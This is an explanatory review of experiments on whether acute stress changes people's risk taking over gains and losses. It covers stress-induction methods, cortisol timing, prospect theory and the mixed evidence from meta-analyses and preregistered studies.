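# Acute stress and risk taking in gains and losses

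## What are acute stress and risk preference, and how are they measured?

Acute stress is the response of body and mind to a demanding or threatening event, such as an exam, an accident or a hostile audience. It lasts from a few minutes to an hour or two, unlike the chronic stress of a bad job or a long illness. Risk preference is a person's tendency to choose or avoid options with uncertain outcomes. To test whether acute stress changes risk preference, psychologists and economists stress one group of volunteers but not another, then have both groups choose between gambles and safer options. Many also compare choices about gains with choices about losses, because people tend to treat the two differently even when calm. Early, small experiments found shifts in both directions, while larger ones have mostly found none. The results differ partly because researchers use different methods to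 produce stress and to measure risk taking.

### The fast response and the slow one

The body reacts to a threat in two stages. The fast stress response runs through the sympathetic nervous system, the nerves that ready the body for effort. These nerves trigger the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, to release adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood. Heart rate and blood pressure rise within seconds, according to *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress*. An opposing set of nerves soon calms the body again, as Labuschagne, Grace and colleagues explain in *An introductory guide to conducting the Trier Social Stress Test*.

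Cortisol comes later because its release depends on a chain of hormones. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland just below it. The pituitary releases a hormone that travels through the blood to the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which then releases cortisol. Cortisol helps free stored energy. It also acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary to slow its own release, so its level eventually falls. Most experimenters measure cortisol in saliva, where its level lags slightly behind the level in blood and peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after a stressor begins.

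A person who faces a gamble two minutes after a shock therefore has high adrenaline and little extra cortisol, and half an hour later the balance has roughly reversed. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) describes two partly overlapping waves of effects in the brain. In roughly the first 15 minutes, attention narrows to the threat and simple habits take over. More than an hour after the stressor, slower effects of cortisol favour flexible, deliberate thinking. Much of their evidence comes from male rodents, and researchers still dispute whether the delay between the stressor and the gamble changes how people take risks.

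### Producing stress in a laboratory

The standard method of inducing acute stress is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and his colleagues introduced in 1993. In the version that Labuschagne and colleagues recommend, the participant has a glucose drink (people with low blood sugar produce less cortisol) and sits quietly for 15 minutes. A researcher then takes the participant to a second room, where a panel of two is waiting, and announces a mock job interview. The participant has five minutes next door to prepare a speech, then returns to the panel. The researcher switches on a video camera in full view and leaves.

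The participant now has to talk for five minutes to people who barely respond, and then do five minutes of mental arithmetic that nobody had mentioned beforehand. In *Fast and slow gene expression changes in blood following acute social stress*, for instance, participants counted backwards from 2,322 in steps of 13 and had to start over after any mistake.

The test is usually thought to work because other people are judging the participant, who has little control over how it goes. *Inducing stress, experiencing stress* (Wesarg-Menzel and Engert, 2026) collected reports from 46 researchers who have used it. Nearly all participants show some discomfort, and researchers stopped the session for a few who cried or fainted. Others enjoyed themselves. One researcher reported that the test had almost no effect on military veterans' self-reported feelings or cortisol. These reports are anecdotal,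 but they show how widely reactions to the same 20-minute test can vary.

A control group needs the same routine without the threat. In *Stress effects on framed decisions* (Pabst, Brand and Wolf, 2013), controls gave a talk alone in a room and did simplified sums. The procedure can also be run in groups, which saves time. In *Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022), up to six people sat side by side with dividers between them, and each spoke for two minutes and did arithmetic for one. Controls read a popular science text aloud at the same time, with no camera running.

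The cold pressor test is a cruder method, in which the participant holds a hand or an arm in water of about 0 to 4 °C for up to three minutes, while controls use warm water. It needs only one experimenter, is painful, and reliably raises blood pressure. Its effect on cortisol is weaker, but Schwabe, Haddad and Schachinger (2008), in *HPA axis activation by a socially evaluated cold-pressor test*, strengthened it by having participants watched during the test. They divided 70 young men into four groups, with cold or warm water, and with or without a camera and a woman watching them throughout. Cortisol rose by at least 2 nanomoles per litre in 70% of the men who were watched in the cold-water test and 40% of those who were not. With warm water, the figures were 27% and 7%. The two cold-water groups did not differ in blood pressure or in how stressful they found the test, so being watched seems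 to have affected cortisol in particular.

Parslow and Rose go too far when they write that the plain cold pressor test triggers no cortisol response. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, used the plain version on 120 people, with the arm in the water up to the elbow, and measured a clear rise.

### Checking that it worked

Researchers usually check the stress response by measuring cortisol in saliva. The participant holds a swab under the tongue for a minute or two, once before the stressor and several times afterwards. Cortisol is high in the morning and falls through the day, so many researchers test in the afternoon and expect the control group's level to fall gradually during the session. They measure the fast response through heart rate, blood pressure or alpha-amylase, a salivary enzyme that is an indirect marker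 of noradrenaline.

Goodman, Janson and Wolf (2017), in *Meta-analytical assessment of the effects of protocol variations on cortisol responses*, pooled 186 studies of the Trier test and found a large effect on cortisol (d = 0.93). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and g is the same measure with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Goodman and colleagues put the cortisol peak at 38 minutes after the start of the test. Schwabe and Schächinger (2018), in *Ten years of research with the Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor Test*, combined 21 studies from their own laboratories on the cold pressor test with an observer. They found an earlier peak, at about 25 minutes, with cortisol back to its starting level by about an hour. An experimenter who uses the timing of one test for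 the other can easily miss the peak.

Even when a stressor works, many people's cortisol barely rises. Researchers call a participant a cortisol responder if the level rises by more than a set amount, often 1.5 nanomoles per litre. By that standard, Schwabe and Schächinger counted about 60% responders to the observed cold pressor test, and they give 70 to 75% as typical for the Trier test. Parslow and Rose found only 53% with the group version. Analysing only the responders focuses on the people whose hormones changed, but it loses the benefit of random assignment to stress or no stress. Responders may have differed from the control group before the session began, so an effect that appears only among them is weaker evidence than an effect across the whole stressed group.

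### Risk aversion and the value of money

The definition of risk aversion relies on expected value, the average outcome of a gamble played over and over. It equals the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of paying 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50. Someone who prefers a sure 50 to that gamble is risk averse, someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking, and someone who doesn't care either way is risk neutral.

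Why would anyone care, if the averages are equal? Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave the answer that most of the stress experiments rely on. People do not value their total wealth, on this theory. They value changes from a reference point, usually the present state of affairs, and each further step away from that point matters a little less than the last. The version that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues fitted to their data looks like this:

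v(x) = x^ρ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^ρ for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the amount of money and v(x) is how much it matters to the person. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the curvature. Doubling the money doubles its value if ρ is 1, but less than doubles it if ρ is below 1. When the multiplier λ (lambda) is greater than 1, losses count for more than gains.

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.92 for their participants when they were not under stress. At that value, a sure gain of 50 has a subjective value of 50^0.92, or about 36.6. A gain of 100 has a subjective value of about 69.2, so a 50% chance of it is worth half that, about 34.6, and the sure gain is preferred. The gamble is worth about as much as a sure gain of 47, so the risk aversion is mild.

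If the gains become losses, a sure loss of 50 is worth −λ × 36.6, and a 50% chance of losing 100 is worth −λ × 34.6. The gamble is now less painful, so the person who avoided risk with gains becomes risk seeking with losses. The size of λ doesn't affect this choice because it multiplies both values.

The loss-aversion parameter λ matters a great deal when a gamble has both a possible gain and a possible loss. A coin toss that wins 100 or loses 60, for example, has an expected value of +20. With ρ at 0.92 and λ at 2.22, the estimate from the same study, the possible gain contributes 34.6 and the possible loss about −48, so the person turns the bet down. If λ were 1, the loss would contribute only about −22 and the person would accept.

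This version uses a single ρ for both gains and losses, so any change in ρ shifts risk taking in opposite directions for the two. A lower ρ means more caution with gains and more gambling with losses, and a higher ρ means less of both. If stress made people take more risks with both gains and losses, a change in ρ could not capture it.

### How people weigh probabilities

Curvature is only half of the theory. People also treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described this with a weighting formula:

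w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight it carries in the decision. They estimated γ (gamma) at 0.61 for gains and used the same formula for losses with an exponent of 0.69. Their value function had an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses and a λ of 2.25. With γ at 0.61, people give too much weight to a 5% chance of winning (about 0.13) and too little to a 50% chance (about 0.42) or a 95% chance (about 0.79).

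All of these are median estimates from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who received a flat fee and never played the gambles for money. Over three sessions they chose between gambles and sure amounts until the computer had narrowed down the sure amount they regarded as equal to each gamble. For gambles between $100 and nothing, the median answers were:

| Chance | Expected value of winning $100 | Equal to a sure gain of | Equal to a sure loss of, if the $100 is a loss |
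|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $8 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $23.50 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $42 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $63 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $84 |

When the chance of winning or losing was 50% or higher, the students showed the familiar pattern of avoiding risk with gains and taking it with losses. They valued a coin toss for $100 at $36, and they preferred a coin toss over losing $100 to giving up $50 for certain. At 5% the pattern reversed. They valued a small chance of winning at more than its average winnings, and they would have given up $8 to avoid a gamble that loses $5 on average. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern. The claim that people gamble when facing losses therefore holds for losses that are fairly likely, but most people in this study were cautious when they faced a small chance of a large loss.

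Each student's valuations of the same gamble were also rather unstable, correlating at only 0.55 on average between two sessions several days apart. This inconsistency, called choice noise, can be mistaken for a change in risk preference.

### Reflection, framing and loss aversion

Writers on stress and risk often run three ideas together, and the sure-50 example is enough to pull them apart.

The reflection effect is a reversal in risk preference, in which people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. The gain and loss choices have different outcomes. Someone who chooses between a sure gain of 50 and a coin toss for 100 will end up no poorer, while someone who chooses between a sure loss of 50 and a coin toss over losing 100 will end up no richer. Tversky and Kahneman note that the theory does not require preferences over gains and losses to mirror each other exactly, and the preferences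 in their table do not.

A study can show a framing effect only if the wording changes while the outcomes stay the same. For example, people in two groups each receive 100. One group chooses between keeping 50 and tossing a coin to keep all or nothing, and the other chooses between losing 50 and tossing a coin to lose all or nothing. The amounts and odds are the same for both groups, so if more people toss the coin in the second, the wording alone has changed their choices, presumably by shifting the reference point from zero to 100.

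Loss aversion is the extra weight people give to losses, the λ in the formula. It affects choices in which a person must weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study would accept a chance of losing $100 only if they had an equal chance of winning about $202. Loss aversion cannot produce the reflection effect, because λ cancels when every option is a loss. A person could show either one without the other.

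Researchers do not always label their results according to these distinctions. Pabst and colleagues gave some participants a game with only wins and others a game with only losses, and called the difference in their choices a framing effect. The two games offered different sums at different odds, so strictly the study compared gains with losses, and its result is not evidence about the effect of wording.

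### The tasks

The cleanest measure of risk preference is a choice between lotteries with stated odds. Parslow and Rose used lists of ten choices between coin tosses. In one list, the safer option always paid 30 or 50 tokens, while the riskier one paid 5 or a larger prize that rose from 60 tokens to 220. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier option once the prize reaches 80. A more cautious person switches at a higher prize, so the switching point measures risk aversion. The researchers can also count inconsistent choices, where someone switches to the riskier option and then back again.

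Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used 150 choices, all involving 50% chances. In 120 of them the gamble held a gain and a loss, and in the other 30 it held only a gain. This mix let them estimate risk attitude (ρ), loss aversion (λ) and the consistency of choice separately. They criticise the more common measure, how often people gamble, because it can fall when people become more averse to risk, give losses more weight or choose less consistently. Their own task is also limited, because no choice involved only losses.

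In the Game of Dice Task, the participant bets on 18 throws of a die, each time choosing a single number or a group of two, three or four numbers. In the gains version that Pabst and colleagues built, a single number won €600 and a group of four won €300. The single number is riskier and also has a lower expected value (€100 against €200), so a participant who avoids it may dislike risk or may just have calculated that the group of four wins more on average. Participants can work out the odds in advance, but they also see the result of every throw and can adjust their bets.

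The Balloon Analogue Risk Task depends much more on learning. The participant pumps up a virtual balloon, earning a little with each pump, and loses the earnings from that balloon if it bursts before they stop. Nobody tells them when a balloon is likely to burst, so they must learn this by trying. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the participant draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay well on most cards but lose money over time because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay less per card but make money over time. The participant knows none of this at the start, so early choices are mostly guesses, and a poor score may reflect slow learning as much as a taste for risk. Since stress can affect learning, a change in behavior on either task doesn't necessarily mean that stress has altered risk preference.

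Sample size limits what all of these measures can detect. Parslow and Rose calculated that with 194 participants they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.47, about half the size of the Trier test's effect on cortisol. They could easily have missed a smaller effect, and most earlier studies had fewer participants. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Some researchers also report a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to their probability under another. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if stress changes nothing as they are if it has an effect of the sizes the researchers thought plausible beforehand.

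## Does acute stress make people take more risks overall?

The main evidence that stress increases risk taking comes from a meta-analysis, *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016), which pooled 32 datasets from 1,829 people. On average, stressed participants took more risks, went after large rewards more often and made more choices that cost them money in the long run. The overall effect was small (d = 0.17). A randomly chosen stressed participant would have a riskier score than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if stress made no difference.

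That single figure covers all three outcomes, which is a problem because a person can lose money in a gambling task either by liking risk or by not understanding the task.

### Poorer decisions or a taste for risk?

Starcke and Brand also checked whether the effect of stress depended on how much the riskier options earned. Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, report that the effect was 0.26 where the riskier options earned less over time and 0.01 everywhere else.

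If stress made people enjoy gambling more, they should also gamble more when the odds are fair or favourable, and the 0.01 suggests that they don't. Perhaps stress makes it harder to work out, or to learn, which option is better. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a participant who never learns which decks lose money will keep drawing from them about half the time. In the Game of Dice Task, a participant who bets at random on one, two, three or four numbers will choose the riskier bets, those on one or two numbers, half the time, while someone who has worked out the odds will rarely do so. Both the participant who hasn't learned the decks and the one who bets at random will score as risk takers, regardless of how they feel about risk.

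Researchers who use the dice task sometimes treat riskier decisions and poorer decisions as the same thing. Pabst and colleagues write of "riskier, i.e., poorer decisions", and they took the riskier bets in several of their experiments as a sign that cortisol impairs the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which people need for planning and using feedback. On that account, stress makes people worse at deciding without changing their preference for risk.

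The breakdown can't prove this because it compares different experiments, and the tasks in which risk loses money also tend to be more like games and to show participants a result after every choice. Stress might increase the appeal of risk only in settings like these. Researchers also don't agree that stress always harms learning. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* describes evidence that stress interferes with learning from feedback, but also evidence that it sharpens attention and speeds up learning. Two later experiments provided a better test by removing the need to learn and measuring preferences directly.

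### Two days of coin tosses

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues tested the same 120 people on two days, about five days apart. Thirty of them held an arm in ice water on both days and 30 on neither. The other 60 did so on one day, half on the first and half on the second, and used lukewarm water on the other day. About ten minutes later they began 150 choices involving coin tosses, which took around 23 minutes. Their cortisol was above its starting level before and after the choices. Each participant began with $30 of real money, and the researchers added or subtracted the results of 15 choices drawn at random.

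To measure how consistently each person chose, the researchers modelled the probability of taking a gamble as:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × D))

Here D is the subjective value of the gamble minus that of the sure option, and μ (mu) is consistency. If μ is 0, the person chooses at random. The higher μ is, the more reliably the person takes the option they value more.

| Measure | Without stress | With stress | 95% interval for the change (log scale) |
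|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude (ρ) | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 2.22 | 2.19 | −0.13 to 0.12 |
| Consistency (μ) | 25.9 | 25.8 | −0.16 to 0.16 |

Small differences on a log scale are close to percentage changes, so the data are compatible with anything from a 12% fall in loss aversion to a 13% rise. For a person with the average ρ, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth a sure $47 without stress, and the interval for ρ allows a value between about $45 and $49 under stress. The same person would accept a coin toss that wins $100 if the possible loss was no more than about $42, and the interval for λ allows a limit between $37 and $48 under stress. If stress changed the average person's preferences in this task, it did not change them by much.

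The null result is more informative because the experiment was sensitive enough to detect another change. On the second day, participants were more loss averse (λ rose 16%, to 2.57) and more consistent (μ rose to 34.3), whether or not they were stressed. The researchers don't know why. They wondered whether people had treated the money as not really theirs until they took some home, but the results only partly fit that idea.

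Other analyses gave the same result. Participants whose cortisol rose more did not choose differently, and the men alone showed no effect either. On the simplest measure, how often people gambled, the 60 participants who had experienced both conditions also showed no difference with and without stress.

The experiment was limited because it used the weaker stressor and included no choices between losses alone. The model also has only one average effect of stress for each measure, so a shift towards risk in some people could offset a shift away from it in others.

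### A test with predictions on record

Parslow and Rose put 97 people through the group version of the stronger stressor and another 97 through the control version. They preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance, which stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. They predicted that stressed people would take more risks and make more errors.

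The participants were mostly economics and business students in Amsterdam. About 35 minutes after the stressor began, when cortisol should have been near its peak, they made 20 choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss. The odds were stated and participants saw no results until the end, so there was nothing to learn during the task. The computer then picked one choice at random and paid it out.

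The stressed group chose the safer toss 13.16 times out of 20 on average, and the control group 12.67 times. The stressed group was slightly more cautious, the opposite of the prediction, but a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time if stress had no effect. The Bayes factor was 3.89 in favour of no difference, and 12.2 when no difference was compared with the prediction of more risk taking.

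Those Bayes factors are less decisive than they look, because the standard prior puts half its weight on effects larger than 0.7 in either direction. An effect of 0.7 would be four times the one Starcke and Brand found. The data are strong evidence against a large increase in risk taking, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.47, which corresponds to about one and a half choices out of 20, but only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. The average scores and the spread of individual scores give a 95% interval for the effect of stress that runs from about 1.4 extra safe choices to about 0.5 fewer. An effect of 0.17 towards risk would mean about 0.6 fewer safe choices, slightly outside the interval. The experiment is therefore some evidence against even a small general increase in risk taking, though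 it is far from conclusive.

### How errors can pass for preferences

Parslow and Rose also tested whether stress makes people choose more erratically, which could be another explanation for the conflict between earlier results. They illustrate the problem with two people who have the same preferences, one of whom makes random errors. Their first list of choices provides a numerical example.

Suppose that A and B are both risk neutral, so each prefers the safer coin toss in two of the ten choices and the riskier one in the other eight. A makes no mistakes and chooses the safer toss twice. B picks the wrong option one time in five. On average, B chooses the safer toss in 1.6 of the two choices where it is the better one, and by mistake in 1.6 of the other eight, for a total of 3.2 safe choices. A researcher who counts safe choices will wrongly conclude that B is more risk averse than A, because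 B's mistakes raise the count.

The bias can also run the other way. If both were very cautious and preferred the safer toss in eight of the ten choices, B would choose it only 6.8 times on average and look bolder than A. Random errors move a person's average count towards five, so the direction of the bias depends on whether their true preference is above or below five.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that random errors in people's choices can distort measures of risk aversion in practice. Other researchers had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. Andersson's team gave a large sample of Danes several choice tasks in which random errors would bias the measure to different degrees. Lower ability went with more risk aversion in some tasks and less in others. The team concluded that ability was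 related to random choice and probably not to risk preference.

If stress made people choose more erratically, they could look bolder in one task and more timid in another even if their preferences hadn't changed. Erratic choices could also produce the pattern in the meta-analysis, because nearly every error is a risky choice in a task where most people learn to avoid the risky options.

But Parslow and Rose found no increase in errors. Stressed participants switched back from the riskier toss to the safer one an average of 1.63 times out of a possible ten, and controls 1.99 times. The Bayes factor against the prediction of more errors was 13.5. Participants who did badly on a four-question reasoning test before the stressor made more errors, but stress did not add to this effect. The researchers then estimated risk attitude and error rate together, using one model in which people misjudge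 close choices and another in which they sometimes click the wrong option. Risk attitude did not differ significantly between the groups in either model.

The μ in the two-day experiment was also the same with and without stress. In *No effect of glucocorticoid and noradrenergic activity on consistency in prosocial choice*, Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) gave 129 people either a drug form of cortisol, a drug that increases noradrenaline, both drugs or neither. Four times over the afternoon, the participants divided money between themselves and a friend or a stranger, at varying exchange rates. Neither drug made people contradict their own choices more often, for instance by favouring one division over another and later doing the reverse. The choices were about sharing, not risk, but the study tested whether stress hormones themselves make people erratic.

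Errors alone therefore don't explain why the experiments disagree, but they may explain part of it, because Parslow and Rose deliberately made their task easy. The odds never changed, only one number differed from choice to choice, and a one-second pause separated the choices. Many earlier experimenters used harder tasks, in which odds and prizes both varied. Stress could increase errors in those tasks but not in simple coin tosses. Nobody has tested this by giving the same stressed people an easy task and a hard one and measuring errors in both.

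### Sixteen experiments and their subgroups

Parslow and Rose also list 16 earlier experiments with a similar stressor or a similar task, including the two-day experiment with ice water. Sorted by result, they look like this:

| Significant effect of stress | Experiments | Participants in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 33, 67, 85, 120, 143 |
| More risk taking only | 5 | 34, 75, 75, 126, 352 |
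| More caution only | 3 | 26, 80, 146 |
| More risk taking in one comparison, more caution in another | 3 | 40, 69, 208 |

Eight of the 16 experiments found more risk taking in at least some cases and six found more caution, with three experiments counted in both groups. This slight lean towards risk is why the researchers predicted more risk taking. But of the 11 experiments that found an effect, only one, a balloon-task experiment with 75 people, found it in the stressed group as a whole with no condition attached. In the others, the effect appeared only in some participants, at some delays or for some kinds of gamble.

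The conditions under which studies found an effect don't form a consistent pattern. In *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion*, Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) found more risk taking among cortisol responders, but only over gains. Cahlíková and Cingl found more caution among cortisol responders, but only in men. Yamakawa and colleagues found more caution only over gains, while Pabst and colleagues found it only over losses. In the largest experiment, *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2017) tested 352 people at three delays after stress and found more risk taking only at the shortest.

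Some of these effects may be real, since stress could plausibly act differently in different people or at different times. But chance produces similarly scattered results when researchers divide a sample often enough. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. A researcher who compares men and women, responders and non-responders, and gains and losses has eight combinations. If stress does nothing and the eight tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is about 34%. Adding three delays makes 24 combinations and raises that probability to about 71%. These figures are only a rough guide because real tests overlap, and nobody outside the teams knows how many comparisons each one tried. This is a reason to give more weight to preregistered experiments.

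Dividing a sample also leaves fewer people in each comparison. Buckert's team had 75 participants and put 55 through the stressor, which left only 20 controls to compare with every subgroup. Dreyer and colleagues tested 80 people, stressed 40 of them, and then split those 40 by how much their cortisol had risen. Participants did the Iowa Gambling Task and also passed the time in an online chatroom whose other members were, unknown to them, part of the experiment. The researchers recorded whether participants agreed to meet one of these strangers. Stressed people with small cortisol rises were more willing to meet a stranger than the unstressed group, but took no more risks in the Iowa task. Those with large rises were no more willing to meet a stranger, and took fewer risks in the Iowa task. The researchers had expected cortisol release to go with more risk taking. Of these four comparisons,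 one showed more risk taking, one showed less and two showed no difference. With about 20 people in each subgroup, such mixed results are hard to interpret.

Experiments with small samples often miss real effects and overestimate the ones they find. The data sets in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis had 57 people on average. With 57 people split evenly between stress and control, a difference must exceed a d of about 0.5 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.17, an experiment of that size will find a significant result only about one time in ten. Those significant results will be about three times too large or more, and occasionally in the wrong direction. A single experiment would need about 1,450 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, far more than any of the 16 data sets had.

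Small experiments continue to conflict with the meta-analysis. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress* (2025), Mulay, Doehring and colleagues had 40 people do arithmetic in a brain scanner, once under time pressure with harsh feedback and once without. Right after each session, they chose between a sure win and a gamble with the same expected value. They took the gamble 37.1% of the time after stress and 40.9% of the time after the easier arithmetic. Comparing people with themselves makes a small sample more sensitive, and the difference was significant (p = 0.028). But 3.8 percentage points is small compared with the variation between participants, who typically differed from the average by about 26 points. *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk taking* (2025), a meta-analysis that includes cortisol, describes earlier findings as inconsistent, and *How virtual urban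 green spaces influence stress and risk-taking* (2026) describes the evidence on acute stress as contradictory.

### Can the meta-analysis and the null results both be right?

To a large extent, acute stress does make people take more risks overall. The two experiments that found no effect used coin tosses with stated odds, so participants didn't have to discover that the risky option was a losing one. In the Amsterdam experiment, taking more risks would have raised participants' average winnings. Maximising those winnings meant choosing the safer toss seven times out of 20, but both groups chose it about 13 times. Starcke and Brand's own breakdown gives an effect of 0.01 for this sort of task, so a null result is what we would expect from their figures.

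The type of stressor may matter too. According to Dreyer and colleagues, Starcke and Brand found an effect of 0.19 for stressors like the Trier test, which cause stress through how a person interprets a social situation. For mainly physical stressors, such as the cold pressor test, the effect was 0.09 and not significant, which makes the null result with ice water a little less surprising. But the gap is small, and finding that only the first effect is significant does not show that the two differ.

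The null results conflict with the popular summary of the meta-analysis, that stress makes people risk seeking. If that were true in general, it should show up in simple gambles, but in the best tests so far it does not. The evidence fits better with the narrower claim that people under stress do somewhat worse at tasks where avoiding risk takes calculation or learning. Even that claim rests mostly on small experiments. If researchers were less likely to publish the ones that found nothing, the true effect is smaller than 0.26.

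Individual differences are harder to rule out. Stress could make some people bolder and others more timid without changing the average. Parslow and Rose acknowledge that they could not test for this, because they saw each person only once. Large opposite shifts would normally make the stressed group's scores more spread out, and the spread was almost the same in the two groups (a standard deviation of 3.37 safe choices with stress and 3.30 without). But shifts of one choice in each direction would barely have widened the spread, so the experiment could not have detected them.

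## Does stress widen the difference between choices about gains and choices about losses?

If stress made people more cautious with gains and bolder with losses, the two shifts could cancel out, and an experiment that measured only overall risk taking would miss both. The idea goes back to 2009, when Anthony Porcelli and Mauricio Delgado of Rutgers University reported that stress strengthened the reflection effect. Three later teams also stressed people and gave them separate choices about gains and losses: Pabst and colleagues, Buckert and colleagues, and Yamakawa, Ohira and colleagues (2016), in *Prolonged Effects of Acute Stress on Decision-Making under Risk*. None found both shifts, and two found a shift in the opposite direction.

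### The cold-water experiment

Porcelli and Delgado compared the gambles people chose after holding a hand in ice-cold water with those they chose after holding it in room-temperature water. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *From Stress to Financial Mess*, some gambles were risky, with a low chance of a high payout, and others were conservative, with a better chance of winning. For example, a person might choose between an 80% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of winning $40. Both gambles are worth $8 on average, but the second is riskier. With losses, the choice would be between an 80% chance of losing $10 and a 20% chance of losing $40.

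Under stress, the volunteers took fewer risks with gains and more risks with losses. Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because they would have moved both kinds of choice towards an even split between safe and risky options, narrowing the gap.

The experiment leaves much unresolved. The volunteers probably had little extra cortisol, because they began choosing immediately after two minutes of cold water. Porcelli and Delgado can't confirm this because they measured only skin conductance, which rises with sweating and tracks the fast stress response. The volunteers also saw the result of each gamble before making the next choice, and Buckert and colleagues suspect that these results influenced their later choices.

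The four experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Stressor | When the choices began | Who was compared | Effect of stress on gains | Effect of stress on losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-water experiment (2009) | Cold water, 2 minutes | At once | The same people with and without stress | Fewer risks | More risks |
| Pabst and colleagues | Trier test | 10 minutes after it ended | 40 stressed people and 40 controls, half of each playing for gains and half for losses | No change | Fewer risks |
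| Yamakawa and colleagues | Trier test | 2 hours after it ended | 26 men, some stressed and some not | Fewer risks, but only when the options were equal on average | No change |
| Buckert and colleagues | Group version of the Trier test | At once, after a half-hour procedure | 26 cortisol responders, 29 non-responders and 20 controls | More risks, but only among responders | No change |

### Are stressed people bolder with losses?

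Only the cold-water experiment found that stress widens the difference. Pabst and colleagues' dice game suggests the opposite. In the losses version, 20 stressed people and 20 controls each started with €1,000 and bet on 18 throws, losing money whenever none of their chosen numbers came up.

| Bet | Chance of losing | Amount lost | Average result per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5 in 6 | €120 | −€100 |
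| Two numbers | 4 in 6 | €200 | −€133 |
| Three numbers | 3 in 6 | €333 | −€166 |
| Four numbers | 2 in 6 | €600 | −€200 |

The risky bets in this version are those on three or four numbers, which lose less often but lose larger amounts. Stressed players chose them less often than controls did (p = 0.037). The published statistics imply a fairly large effect (about d = 0.67), but with 20 people in each group, a much smaller effect would not have been significant.

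As in the gains version, though, the risky bets are also worse on average, so stressed players may have become more cautious or may have worked out the odds. The players who took the risky bets probably weren't following prospect theory closely either. With ρ at 0.92, the value formula favours the single number, and ρ would have to fall below about 0.57 for it to favour the four-number bet (ignoring probability weighting). Pabst and colleagues suggest that the unstressed players were just trying to lose as seldom as possible, without calculating which bet was better.

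The team offers several explanations for the effect of stress, two of which contradict each other. Stress might have made players more calculating, so that they worked out the averages, or it might have made them think less, so that they looked only at the size of the possible loss. Either way, they would bet on one number. The team favors the explanation that stress dampens the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, because patients with damage there show little loss aversion. But the team did not measure brain activity, and the players received a flat €12 whatever they bet, so no real money was at risk.

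Buckert and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 10 points for certain and a gamble that might lose 15, 20 or 30, and later converted points from randomly chosen trials into euros. Stress did not significantly change these choices, even among people whose cortisol had risen. Yamakawa and colleagues also found no effect of stress on choices about losses.

Cold water hurts, so research on pain is also relevant. In *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, people in pain took the risky option 37% of the time in the first round of choices about losses, compared with 30% for people who were not in pain. The difference was in the direction Porcelli and Delgado would expect, but it was not significant (p = 0.28).

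### Are they more cautious with gains?

The support for this half of the claim is somewhat better. Yamakawa and colleagues had male students in Nagoya either take the Trier test or read newspapers. Two hours later, the students chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. The choices involved either gains or losses, and the gamble was worth more than, less than or the same as the sure outcome on average, which made six kinds of choice. Stress reduced gambling in one of them, when the choice involved gains and the two options were worth the same on average.

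Even there, the difference was modest. When the students had taken the sure option on the previous trial, the stressed group gambled 27% of the time and the controls 34%. After winning a gamble, the figures were 51% and 54%, and after an unsuccessful gamble they were 46% and 44%.

The paper also has some problems with its numbers. Its abstract lists 14 stressed men and 12 controls, but the rest of the text implies 12 stressed men and 14 controls. The team reports a significant correlation (r = −0.39) among 12 stressed men, in which those with larger rises in cortisol gambled less on the equal choices. With 12 people, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.2. It would be just significant across all 26 men, but it might then reflect only the difference between the stressed group and the controls.

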